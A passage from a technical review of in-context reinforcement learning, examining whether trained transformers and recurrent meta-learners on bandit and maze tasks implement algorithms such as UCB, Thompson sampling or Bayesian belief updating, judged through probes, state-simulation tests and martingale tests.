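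These are worst-case bounds, and a cruder version of the same procedure might fit into fewer layers. But the trained network came close to LinUCB's regret even though it cannot be the constructed one, so it must use an approximation that takes less computation. The regret curves don't show whether that approximation still solves a ridge regression step by step.

The objection is weaker for bandits with separate arms, because the matrix $G_t$ is then diagonal and no iterative solution is necessary. One attention layer can collect each arm's pull count and total reward by matching past actions to that arm, and a feed-forward network can approximate the average and the bonus from those two numbers. A small transformer could plausibly learn this. The intricate parts of the construction are needed only when actions share information through their features.

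In early experiments by Lin and colleagues, trained transformers generalised poorly when the reward distribution changed or when there were more rounds than in training. This is evidence against exact emulation, because UCB's formula applies to any number of rounds and the constructions approximate their algorithms on every input the theorems cover. The trained networks therefore match their targets on familiar records but have not learned the general rule. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm the trained networks run.

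A model trained to imitate an algorithm can also learn a systematically different rule. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to imitate UCB on bandits. The models often earned more reward than UCB, and their choices resembled variants of UCB that can abandon an arm too early after a few low rewards. They still generalised to horizons six times as long as those in training, so good performance on longer tasks does not show that a network has learned its teacher's exploration rule.

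### Looking inside trained bandit transformers

Direct evidence from inside such networks is scarce. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) has the most relevant design. It trains transformers to predict the actions of UCB, Q-learning and a Bayesian planner, then freezes the networks and fits a linear probe from each one's summary of the interaction history to the quantities that the algorithm it imitates would store. For UCB, these are each arm's pull count and reward sum. The training objective never includes these quantities, so the network would have to learn to compute them on its own.

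The experiment has three useful controls. The first applies the probe to untrained transformers, to measure how much it can decode from the architecture with random weights. The second shuffles the feedback between records, to test whether the decoded quantities depend on the correct rewards. The third permutes the probe's targets and leaves the network unchanged, to test whether the probe itself leaks information about the answer.

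Even a perfect probe for counts and sums would not show that a transformer runs UCB, because the greedy rule, UCB1 and Thompson sampling can all compute their choices from the same numbers. In the two-arm history, these are 4 pulls and a total reward of 3 for one arm, and 2 pulls and a total reward of 1 for the other. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* proves that, under its assumptions, a transformer's action probabilities in Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits depend on the history only through these counts and sums. UCB differs from the other two algorithms in the next step, where the network turns a count into a bonus and adds it to an average.

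No published study seems to have found that step in a trained bandit transformer, with either a probe or an ablation. A probe for the bonus would be ambiguous because the bonus is a function of the count, so a network that encodes only the count may appear to encode the bonus too. Even if a probe decoded the bonus, that would not show that the bonus affects the choice. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the language model Gemma 2 27B wrote out roughly correct UCB scores when instructed to follow the algorithm, but then chose greedily.

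An intervention on the count would be more informative. Suppose arm 2 had paid 10 times in 20 pulls instead of once in 2, with arm 1's record unchanged. Arm 2's average would still be 0.5, but UCB1 would switch to arm 1, scoring it about 2.01 against 1.06 for arm 2. Researchers could copy the activations that encode arm 2's count from the longer record into a run on the shorter one. If the network adds a count-based bonus to the average, its preference for arm 2 should fall while its estimate of arm 2's average stays the same. Blocking those activations should remove the preference for less-tried arms but leave the preference for better-paying ones.

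## Recurrent agents as Bayesian learners

To learn about a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, a Bayesian learner needs to remember only pull counts and reward sums, the same quantities that researchers look for in bandit transformers. According to the Bayesian account, a network will learn to track such quantities even without being trained to copy an algorithm, because it needs them to earn reward. Researchers first tested this idea on recurrent networks trained over a distribution of tasks, a procedure called meta-training.

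### Why training on reward favours the Bayes-optimal policy

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, set out the argument for bandits. Let $\omega$ stand for a task's unknown parameters, $p(\omega)$ for the distribution of training tasks, and $h_t$ for the record up to step $t$. Training maximises the reward averaged over all tasks, but the network's choices can depend on $\omega$ only through $h_t$. Across all the tasks that could have produced a given record, action $a$ yields reward $r$ with probability

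$$p(r\mid a,h_t)=\int p(r\mid a,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid h_t)\,d\omega$$

Here $p(\omega\mid h_t)$ is the Bayesian posterior, with the training distribution as the prior. The many bandits are therefore equivalent to a single decision problem whose state is the record and whose rewards follow this formula. The policy that earns the most in this problem is the Bayes-optimal policy, which also has the highest possible training score. Training never computes a posterior, because sampling tasks from $p(\omega)$ has the same effect.

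A Bayes-optimal player takes into account what it could learn from each choice. Suppose one arm pays 0.55 on average, which the player knows, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the known arm is better, since the unknown arm pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm first is worth

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.108$$

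because a success raises its expected payoff to 2/3, and after a failure the player can go back to the known arm. Two pulls of the known arm are worth only 1.10. Thompson sampling would try the unknown arm with probability 0.45 in both cases. Both rules use the same posterior but turn it into different choices.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training reaches it. It also constrains behaviour more than mechanism. A Bayes-optimal choice depends on the record only through the posterior and the number of steps left. The network's hidden state must therefore differ between records that require different later behaviour, but it can also differ between records with the same posterior.

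### How closely trained networks match Bayesian behaviour

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared the order in which different learners learn the components of a regression problem. He meta-trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gated memory cells, on many linear maps from inputs to outputs, and trained an ordinary two-layer network on one map at a time. The ordinary network learned the strongest components of the map first, and making a component 50 times weaker slowed its learning by a factor of about 9. For the meta-trained LSTM the factor was only 1.05, so it learned all components almost together, as exact Bayesian regression does.

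This is evidence that the LSTM does not learn the way a deep network does during training, but it does not rule out gradient descent on a single linear map, because that would also learn every component at the same rate with the uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs that Rabinowitz used. The LSTM also failed to learn components much stronger than those in its training tasks, which is consistent with a prior learned in training.

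Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They tested the theory of Ortega and colleagues (2019) that meta-trained agents perform Bayesian updates internally and that their memory tracks the sufficient statistics of the task. They trained LSTMs on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. In ten of these, the network predicted the next observation from a source with hidden parameters, such as a coin of unknown bias. In the other four, it was trained to maximise reward on two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian rewards.

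For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones at every step. For the bandits, they compared only total reward, because several policies can be optimal. They evaluated ten training runs per task on 500 episodes each and found the networks almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The runs started from different random weights and behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour. In example episodes, the networks continued to match the Bayesian agents up to 30 steps, although training episodes lasted only 20.

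The bandit result is the weaker of the two, since quite different rules can earn similar rewards over 20 pulls. The benchmark is also slightly inexact. The Bayesian player chose the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score that combines an arm's expected reward with the value of learning more about it. This is optimal when the game never ends and later rewards count for less, but not in general when the game stops after 20 pulls.

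### Mapping one agent's states onto the other's

To compare the computations as well as the behaviour, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a state machine. At every step, the machine combines its previous state $s_{t-1}$ with the new input $x_t$ to produce an output and a new state:

$$y_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=g(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a function $\phi$ from $N$'s states to $M$'s states that preserves transitions and outputs. If $N$ is in state $s$, $M$ is in state $\phi(s)$, and both receive the same input, they must produce the same output, and $\phi$ must map $N$'s new state to $M$'s new state. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

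Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested this approximately. They gave both agents the same inputs and reduced the LSTM's state to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian agent's statistics (two to four). They then trained a small network to serve as $\phi$ and evaluated it on new episodes. The state dissimilarity is the squared error between the translated states and the other agent's actual states. The output dissimilarity measures how much the outputs change when the translated state replaces the original.

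Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian states worked well on both measures, so the Bayesian agents simulated the networks. When Bayesian states were translated into LSTM states, the outputs often differed noticeably.

Mikulik and colleagues explain the asymmetry with coin flips. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both contain two heads and one tail, so under a uniform prior the Bayesian agent is in the same state after either sequence and predicts heads with probability 3/5. The LSTM can make the same prediction after both sequences while its hidden state still reflects their order, since nothing in the training objective rewards it for merging the two states. A function can map both LSTM states to the one Bayesian state, but no function can map that state back to both. At best, it can map it to a point in between, which the LSTM may never have visited and from which it may produce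 a different output.

This explanation is plausible, but Mikulik and colleagues only suspect it. The test may also have contributed to the asymmetry. To put a Bayesian state into the LSTM, they set all but two to four dimensions of its activity to their average values. The retained dimensions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance after training, but the other dimensions could still affect the output.

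Success in translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's is weaker evidence than it seems. In the bandits, even untrained LSTMs had low state dissimilarity. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every sequence of inputs, so its state implicitly records the whole history. A flexible enough $\phi$ can then compute the Bayesian statistics from it. If the trained network also behaves like the Bayesian agent, the outputs will agree after translation too. Success in this direction therefore adds little evidence beyond the behavioural match. Only the reverse translation tests whether the network has reduced the history to a belief, and those results were mixed.

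### The hidden state as a belief about the task

In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) treat the identity of the current task as a hidden part of the environment's state. An agent in such an environment has to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. Alver and Precup hypothesise that the LSTM's hidden state plays this role, and they tested this by changing what the network could remember.

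One experiment compared a standard agent, which kept its hidden state across the episodes of a task, with an agent whose hidden state was reset after every episode. From the second episode on, the reset agent was told which task it was in. If the standard agent carries over a belief about the task, the two agents should behave alike.

In the first experiment, one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Both agents chose at random on the first of ten pulls and correctly afterwards, so their total reward averaged 9.5. In the second experiment, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the next.

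Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief state, but their experiments support only the claim that it carries the information needed to identify the task. In the bandit, a single pull reveals which arm gives the reward, so the belief goes from 50 per cent to certainty. An agent that repeated a rewarded choice and switched after an unrewarded one would do equally well without representing any probabilities. A task in which noisy rewards gradually shifted the odds would be a better test.

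They also use the hypothesis to explain results from other studies. A recurrent agent trained to make a simulated ant robot run forward could not make it run backward. They attribute this to the agent's belief covering only the training tasks. They argue that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' network seems to make model-based choices because computing a belief requires a model of the task.

### When the best policy does not learn

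A Bayes-optimal agent may also ignore what it could learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a bandit in which one arm always pays 0 and the other pays a noisy reward with an unknown mean $\mu$. The mean varies between tasks around −1 with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. If an agent with $T$ pulls tries the noisy arm $n$ times and then keeps to the arm that looks better, its expected total reward is

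$$-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu\,\mathbf 1(\hat\mu_n>0)\right]$$

where $\hat\mu_n$ is the posterior mean after $n$ trials, and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the expected cost of exploring, and the second is the expected gain from exploiting the noisy arm when it looks good.

With $\sigma_p=1$, the noisy arm is better in about 16 per cent of tasks. If $T=100$ and $\sigma_l=1$, the formula gives an optimum of two trials, for an expected total of about 2.3. If $\sigma_l=3$, any exploration lowers the average reward, so the best policy is to take the safe arm every time, even though learning which arm is better would still be useful. With 1,000 pulls at the same noise level, exploring raises the average reward again, and the best $n$ is a little over 20. The formula slightly understates the value of exploring because it fixes $n$ in advance,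 while an optimal agent could stop early after bad results.

Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTMs on reward across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The boundary between exploring and not exploring matched the prediction, including how it moved with the number of pulls. In the networks that explored, the hidden state settled in one of two regions, depending on which arm was better. In a network trained where not exploring was optimal, it settled in the same region whichever arm was better. A network trained on reward doesn't have to represent a belief that never changes the optimal choice.

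Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on a task where exploring was slightly better. Some explored, and others never tried the noisy arm. The argument for Bayes-optimality applies to the best policy, but training can stop at a local optimum.

The learned strategy also depended on the length of training episodes. In a gridworld with a small reward in a fixed place and larger ones in unknown places, agents trained on short episodes went straight to the small reward, while those trained on longer episodes explored. Both did worse when test episodes were much longer or shorter than training episodes, so they had not learned a general exploration rule that adapts to the time available.

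Limiting a network's capacity can also change the strategy it learns. Binz and Schulz trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits while restricting their description length, roughly the amount of information needed to store their weights. Under tight limits, the networks' choices were noisy and depended mainly on the difference between the arms' estimated rewards. With looser limits, the choices depended more on that difference divided by the overall uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling. The least restricted networks also gave a small bonus to the more uncertain arm, as UCB does. All the networks were trained on the same reward objective, so one of these patterns in a network's choices does not by itself show what it was trained to do.

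### Training the network to predict

If reward does not lead a network to merge equivalent histories, a different objective might. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trains a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward. The network passes its memory through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which represents a distribution over hidden variables by its mean and variance. A penalty discourages unnecessary changes to this distribution from one step to the next. A separate policy network uses the bottleneck to choose actions, but its reward signal does not train the recurrent network. The comparison agent has the same layers without the prediction modules, and the reward signal trains the whole agent.

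Kuo and colleagues repeated the simulation test with inputs generated by the Bayes-optimal agent. The table gives the state dissimilarity for the harder direction, from Bayesian states to network states, in three of their tasks.

| Task | Layer | Reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Bottleneck | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Two-armed bandit | Recurrent | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Moving tiger | Bottleneck | 0.071 | 0.023 |
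| Moving tiger | Recurrent | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | Bottleneck | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Oracle bandit | Recurrent | 0.537 | 0.393 |

In the tiger task, the agent has to open one of two doors while avoiding a tiger that may change doors at each step. For a small penalty, it can listen for a hint, which in this version was right 70 per cent of the time. The oracle bandit has ten ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 5 and the rest 1, and an eleventh arm whose small reward reveals which arm gives 5. The best policy is to pull the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identifies. The reward-only agent learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not consistently use the information, while the agent trained to predict found the optimal policy.

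In the two-armed bandit, both agents earned close to the optimal reward, yet the error for the bottleneck was almost seven times lower with prediction. Agents can therefore behave near-optimally with different representations. Both agents had a bottleneck, so the bottleneck itself does not explain the difference. The penalty is not the main cause either, because the error was still only 0.010 when Kuo and colleagues removed it. In the oracle bandit, however, removing the penalty made the outputs much less like those of the Bayesian agent.

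Prediction did not always lower the error. In the easier direction, from network to Bayesian states, the reward-only bottleneck had the lower error in several tasks, including a bandit whose arms changed over time (0.003 against 0.009). In the harder direction, from Bayesian to network states, prediction nearly doubled the recurrent layer's error in the two-armed bandit. The recurrent layer carries memory from one step to the next, and the network computes the bottleneck from it. The bottleneck can therefore hold a compact belief while the recurrent layer still distinguishes between equivalent histories. In that case, the network computes a belief from its memory at each step but does not use that belief as the state it updates.

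Better representations may improve performance. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving tiger with hints that were right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80 per cent of the time. The agent trained to predict scored −15.9 on average, against −25.6 for the reward-only agent. The agents differed in their training as well as their representations, so the result doesn't establish that the compact belief caused the improvement.

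The simulation test requires a known Bayes-optimal agent for comparison, so it is limited to small tasks. In larger tasks, the optimal policy is usually intractable, and collecting trajectories that cover enough of the possible experiences is harder. Alver and Precup expect their conclusions to apply to agents with any kind of memory, but they tested only LSTMs. A recurrent network has to keep everything it will need in a fixed-size hidden state, whereas a transformer can access the full history at every step and so has less need to store a compact belief.

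## Whether transformers update a Bayesian posterior

The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues is more closely linked to Bayesian inference than recurrent agents trained on reward are, because its training loss is smallest when it outputs the posterior probability that each action is best. Sampling actions from those probabilities is Thompson sampling. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of whether trained networks behave this way.

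### From log loss to Thompson sampling

Each training example pairs a record $D$ from a random task $\tau$ with a label $a^*$, the task's best action. The network outputs probabilities $M(a\mid D)$, and its loss is $-\log M(a^*\mid D)$.

Many tasks can produce the same record. Let $P(a\mid D)$ be the probability that action $a$ is best, given that the record is $D$. The average loss on that record is

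$$-\sum_aP(a\mid D)\log M(a\mid D)=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and is zero only when $M=P$, so the loss is smallest when the network outputs

$$M(a\mid D)=P(a\mid D)=\int\mathbf 1[a\text{ is best in }\tau]\;p(\tau\mid D)\,d\tau$$

Thompson sampling chooses $a$ with exactly this probability, so it is the target in Lin and colleagues' imitation theorem when the labels are optimal actions.

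In the two-arm record used earlier to compare UCB with Thompson sampling, arm 1 paid in 3 of 4 pulls and arm 2 in 1 of 2. If payout rates are uniformly distributed across tasks, arm 1 is better in 5/7 of the cases that produce this record. A network that gives arm 1 probability $q$ has an average loss of $-\frac57\log q-\frac27\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=5/7$. At that minimum, the network explores arm 2 with probability 2/7 because arm 2 is the correct label in 2/7 of these cases.

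Thompson sampling draws one task and follows its best policy for a whole episode. In tasks with several states, a network that sampled a new task at every step could instead walk towards one possible goal and then turn back towards another. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add the episode's earlier states and actions to the input in their theorem. During pretraining, these actions come from the optimal policy of the same task as the label, so the network learns to choose actions consistent with those already taken. They leave out this extra input in their experiments and call that version an approximation.

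### What the derivation assumes

The equivalence requires a network that matches $P(a\mid D)$ exactly. To justify this, Lee and colleagues cite a bound for a finite class of predictors $\mathcal F$ that contains the correct one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best-fitting predictor after $N$ examples satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|M(\cdot\mid D)-P(\cdot\mid D)\|_1^2\le\frac{8\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}$$

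The bound gives no guarantee at the scale of the later tests. Chen and colleagues used four layers of width 32, with about 50,000 weights in total, and 80,000 training tasks for the simpler bandits. If each weight could take 256 values, the bound would be about 28, but the squared distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 4. The bound also covers only the average error on records like those in training.

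The test tasks must also come from the training distribution, because that distribution serves as the prior. Lee and colleagues allow some mismatch, and their regret bound grows by at most a factor of $C$ if no task is more than $C$ times as likely in testing as in training.

Finally, the data-collection policy may depend on the task only through the record so far, because otherwise the actions themselves reveal something about the task. Lee and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by pretraining a network on records with extra pulls of the optimal arm. A Bayesian learner would then treat frequent pulls as evidence that an arm is good. The network did come to behave like a lower-confidence-bound rule, which avoids rarely tried arms, while the original network still resembled Thompson sampling. Both networks were trained with the same loss and labels, so this difference is good qualitative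 evidence for the Bayesian account.

### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Chen and colleagues use a broad definition of a posterior sampler. A transformer qualifies if some prior over the task parameters $\theta$, and some rule $K(a\mid\theta)$ that does not depend on the record, give its action probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Thompson sampling is the case where $K$ always picks the best action for $\theta$. If $K$ is the behaviour of an imperfect expert, the network performs Bayesian imitation. The definition concerns only outputs, so a network can satisfy it without representing a posterior.

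The first condition is that the transformer's output stays the same under any change to the context that preserves the sufficient statistic. In Bernoulli bandits, and in Gaussian bandits with known noise, that statistic is again each arm's pull count and total reward, so the order of the rewards must not affect the output. In linear bandits, the statistic is $\sum_tx_tx_t^\top$ and $\sum_tx_tr_t$, where $x_t$ is the feature vector of the chosen arm and $r_t$ its reward.

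The second condition is the martingale property: a belief must equal its own expected future value. For arm 1 in the two-arm record, the posterior is Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3. One more pull succeeds with probability 2/3, giving Beta(5, 2) with mean 5/7, and otherwise gives Beta(4, 3) with mean 4/7. The expected new mean is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac57+\frac13\cdot\frac47=\frac23$$

A learner's current belief should equal the average of its possible beliefs after the next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, because it should already have made any change it could predict. The same holds for the action probabilities of a posterior sampler. Thompson sampling now chooses arm 1 with probability 5/7. After another pull of arm 1, that probability rises to 65/84 if the pull is rewarded and falls to 25/42 if it is not. The average of these two values, weighted by the predicted probability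 of each outcome, is again 5/7.

The martingale condition applies to posterior *sampling*, and other Bayesian agents can violate it. For example, an agent could update its posterior correctly but always choose the arm with the higher posterior mean. It now chooses arm 1 with certainty. If the next three pulls of arm 1 all fail, which has probability 1/14, the agent will switch to arm 2. Its expected probability of choosing arm 1 after those pulls is 13/14, not 1. This agent would pass the invariance test and fail the martingale test, so a martingale failure in action probabilities does not rule out Bayesian updating.

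### How the tests work

Chen and colleagues trained networks on five-armed Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits with records of up to 500 pulls, and on ten-armed linear bandits with up to 200. They tested the networks on records from either the network's own play (online) or another policy (offline).

They changed records in two ways that preserve the sufficient statistic. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Replacement, which they did not use for rewards of 0 or 1, substitutes for each reward the arm's average plus uniform noise, centred so that the total stays the same. If $\sigma(D)$ is the changed record, the difference for arm $a$ is

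$$X_a=\pi(a\mid D)-\pi(a\mid\sigma(D))$$

A posterior sampler has $X_a=0$ on every record. No trained network is likely to meet that standard, so Chen and colleagues tested a relaxed null hypothesis, that $X_a$ averages zero over tasks and records. They ran each test on 5,000 tasks using Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the t-test that covers all the arms at once.

The martingale test needs a network that can continue a record by itself, so the network must predict rewards as well as actions. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants with an added reward head that predicts a Gaussian distribution. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson sampling. For each test, the team generated 5,000 continuations of one starting record and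 checked whether the average action probabilities had changed.

### Results

The table gives the number of tests that rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

| | DPT | DPT′ | GDPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient-statistic invariance | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| Martingale property | – | 80 of 80 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions were Bernoulli bandits with online starting records, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

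These failures occurred despite good performance. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT closely matched Thompson sampling in regret and in its results when choosing from a fixed record, but its action probabilities on fixed records still differed from Thompson sampling's.

Most of the p-values are extremely small, but with 5,000 samples even a slight departure from zero can produce one. Dividing $T^2$ by the number of samples gives an effect size, which is the squared average shift, in units of the shift's standard deviation, for the combination of arms where it is largest. For DPT, the p-values imply average shifts of about 0.08 standard deviations in the weakest case (replacement in linear bandits with 25 pulls), about 0.3 for sorting 50 pulls in offline Gaussian records, and more than 0.5 for replacement in longer Gaussian records. The shifts are therefore systematic, but the changes in probability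 could still be small. Chen and colleagues plot the distance from Thompson sampling and the changes in each arm's probability but don't give numerical values.

Sensitivity to order does not explain all the failures. Chen and colleagues retrained DPT and DPT′ for Gaussian bandits without positional information or causal masking, and put each record in a standard order before averaging over its positions. Sorting then had no effect, as the design guarantees, but every replacement and martingale test still rejected. The networks therefore respond to individual reward values in ways that counts and totals do not capture, possibly because a layer transforms each reward nonlinearly before attention averages the results.

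### How much the rejections show

The relaxed null hypothesis makes the sorting results hard to interpret. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the tasks, data collection and sorting are all symmetric across the five arms. If a network were symmetric too, it would choose each arm with an average probability of 1/5 before and after sorting, so the average difference would be zero even if its choices depended strongly on order. The networks for which the null was rejected must therefore treat the arms unequally. The rejections are still evidence against exact posterior sampling, because sorting a record never changes a posterior sampler's choice probabilities, but they don't measure how sensitive the networks are to order. The average absolute difference would be more informative.

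The changed records also differ from those in training. Rewards in the Gaussian bandits had a standard deviation of 0.3 around each arm's mean, while the replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58. A learner given the noise level should be unaffected by this difference, but a learned approximation may be accurate only for rewards like those in training. The original DPT should also be less sensitive to order than the version in these tests, because Lee and colleagues used no positional encoding and shuffled the records for the basic bandits, while Chen and colleagues added learned positions.

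The martingale results have a more serious problem, since a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail the test. Its reward head is trained to predict the *best* action's reward, but its continuations use that prediction for whichever action is sampled. In the two-arm record, a continuation that picks arm 2 should produce an average reward of 0.5. A reward head trained on the best arm's reward would predict about 0.7, so sampling arm 2 would tend to make arm 2 look better. The DPT′ failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the original DPT is a posterior sampler.

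GDPT is a fairer test because it learns from the rewards that actually followed each action. But its reward head is Gaussian even in Bernoulli bandits, so its continuations can contain fractional rewards that never occur in training. In the Gaussian bandits, the mean rewards are uniformly distributed. If the Thompson sampler that produced the training records assumed a Gaussian prior, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, even a perfect imitation of those records would combine actions based on one prior with rewards based on another, causing a small martingale violation.

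The invariance failures are therefore the more reliable result. They show that these networks don't sample exactly from the posterior under the assumed reward models, but they don't show how far the networks are from Thompson sampling on ordinary records.

### Whether approximately Bayesian is enough

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that no finite network computes a posterior exactly, so an exact test will always fail with enough data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, develop this reply for language models. They accept that predictions which depend on the order of unordered data cannot be exactly Bayesian, and ask how much the dependence costs. If the data come from a Bayesian model with predictions $b_t$, a network with predictions $q_t$ has an expected extra log loss of

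$$\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

For the decision-pretrained transformer, the corresponding quantity is the gap between its training loss and the loss of the exact posterior. This gap measures how far the model is from Thompson sampling on records like those it was trained on, so a paper claiming that the model approximately samples from the posterior should report it.

Chlon and colleagues found small gaps in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. After 256 observations from a source of zeros and ones, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (They had mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions.)

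A model's predictions can depend considerably on the order of the data even when its loss is small. At an average divergence of 0.020 bits, the paper's inequality allows a typical difference of up to 0.17 between the probabilities a model gives for two orderings of the same data.

It is also only weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular. With 256 binary observations, the 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities were off by about 0.04 on average. That error is much larger than the difference between the Bayesian prediction and the plain observed frequency, which is less than 0.002 at that point. Chlon and colleagues report that the models are closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency, most clearly with few observations, and that this advantage disappears as the two predictions converge. Small samples favour the Bayesian prediction partly because plain frequencies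 give zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared yet.

The reply shows that a model can fail an exact test and still make nearly Bayesian predictions. The case for bandit transformers also requires measuring how far their predictions are from those of the exact posterior, especially in short records, where priors matter and the candidate algorithms differ most. A small gap would still be evidence only about outputs. The simulation tests on recurrent agents at least compare internal states.

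### Martingale tests on language models

The martingale test used on bandit transformers comes from earlier work on language models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models a series of random observations, had them generate more, and checked whether the generated data drifted. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all now several generations old.

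Given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 more flips. With Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a synthetic medical task in which text described symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate check on coin flips, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly as data was added than a Bayesian learner's would.

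Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but concede that language models can at best approximate Bayesian inference and that errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step, it would err at least once in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step ones. Failures on short continuations are therefore stronger evidence against the hypothesis than failures on long ones.

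Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Given enough flips of a biased coin, the models they tested broadly followed Bayesian updates, and most of the deviations came from poorly calibrated priors. Poorly calibrated priors do not explain the martingale failures, however, because the martingale property holds for any prior.

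Later work measures how much models violate the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts which way reasoning will change it. A Bayesian reasoner would score zero on average, and larger scores indicate larger violations.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but do not prove one. Even the full martingale property would not guarantee sensible learning, because a model that always repeated its first answer would satisfy it while treating a single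 random draw as conclusive evidence.

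## Computations stored in context tokens

A transformer solving a bandit task can base every choice on a few counts and sums. One solving a maze must also join separate steps of experience into a route, and it can do part of that work before the input specifies where the agent must act. Fang and Rajan argue that their trained transformer works this way, and they could not match its strategy to any textbook method.

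### Gridworlds and branching mazes

Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer with GPT-2's architecture to predict optimal actions, as Lee and colleagues had done. The tasks were 5×5 gridworlds and tree-shaped mazes. The input began with the context, a record of experience, and ended with the query, the state in which the agent must act. Because attention is causal, the network's computations at the context tokens are the same for every query. They can depend on the layout and the reward's location, but not on the agent's starting point.

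Each test environment used new state encodings, the vectors that identify the states, so the network could not recognise a place from training and had to infer from the record which states were neighbours. Fang and Rajan report that the network's internal representations came to reflect the layout of each environment and aligned across environments. This alignment lets the later layers apply one learned computation to every environment.

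The network did better than Q-learning in new environments, but this is weak evidence about its mechanism because the transformer had already trained on many similar environments, while Q-learning starts each one from scratch. The shortcut test is more informative. The network took shortcuts absent from the record in over 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. Tabular Q-learning applied to the record could not prefer a move that was missing from it. However, a shortcut does not establish planning, since an agent that knows the direction of the goal can take one without considering any route.

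### Looking for values

If the network relied on a value function, its activations should encode each state's value. In the mazes, Fang and Rajan could decode values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward (one or two, according to an appendix). They take this as evidence against standard model-free learning.

The result is less damaging to the TD account than it appears. In the construction of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, a reward moves back one transition per layer, so a three-layer TD network would produce correct values near the reward and zeros further away. Short-range decoding is roughly what we would expect from such a network. However, it could not choose well in distant states, where all its estimates would be zero, unless it had another rule for them. The example below shows a very simple rule that works in a tree.

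### Looking for a search at decision time

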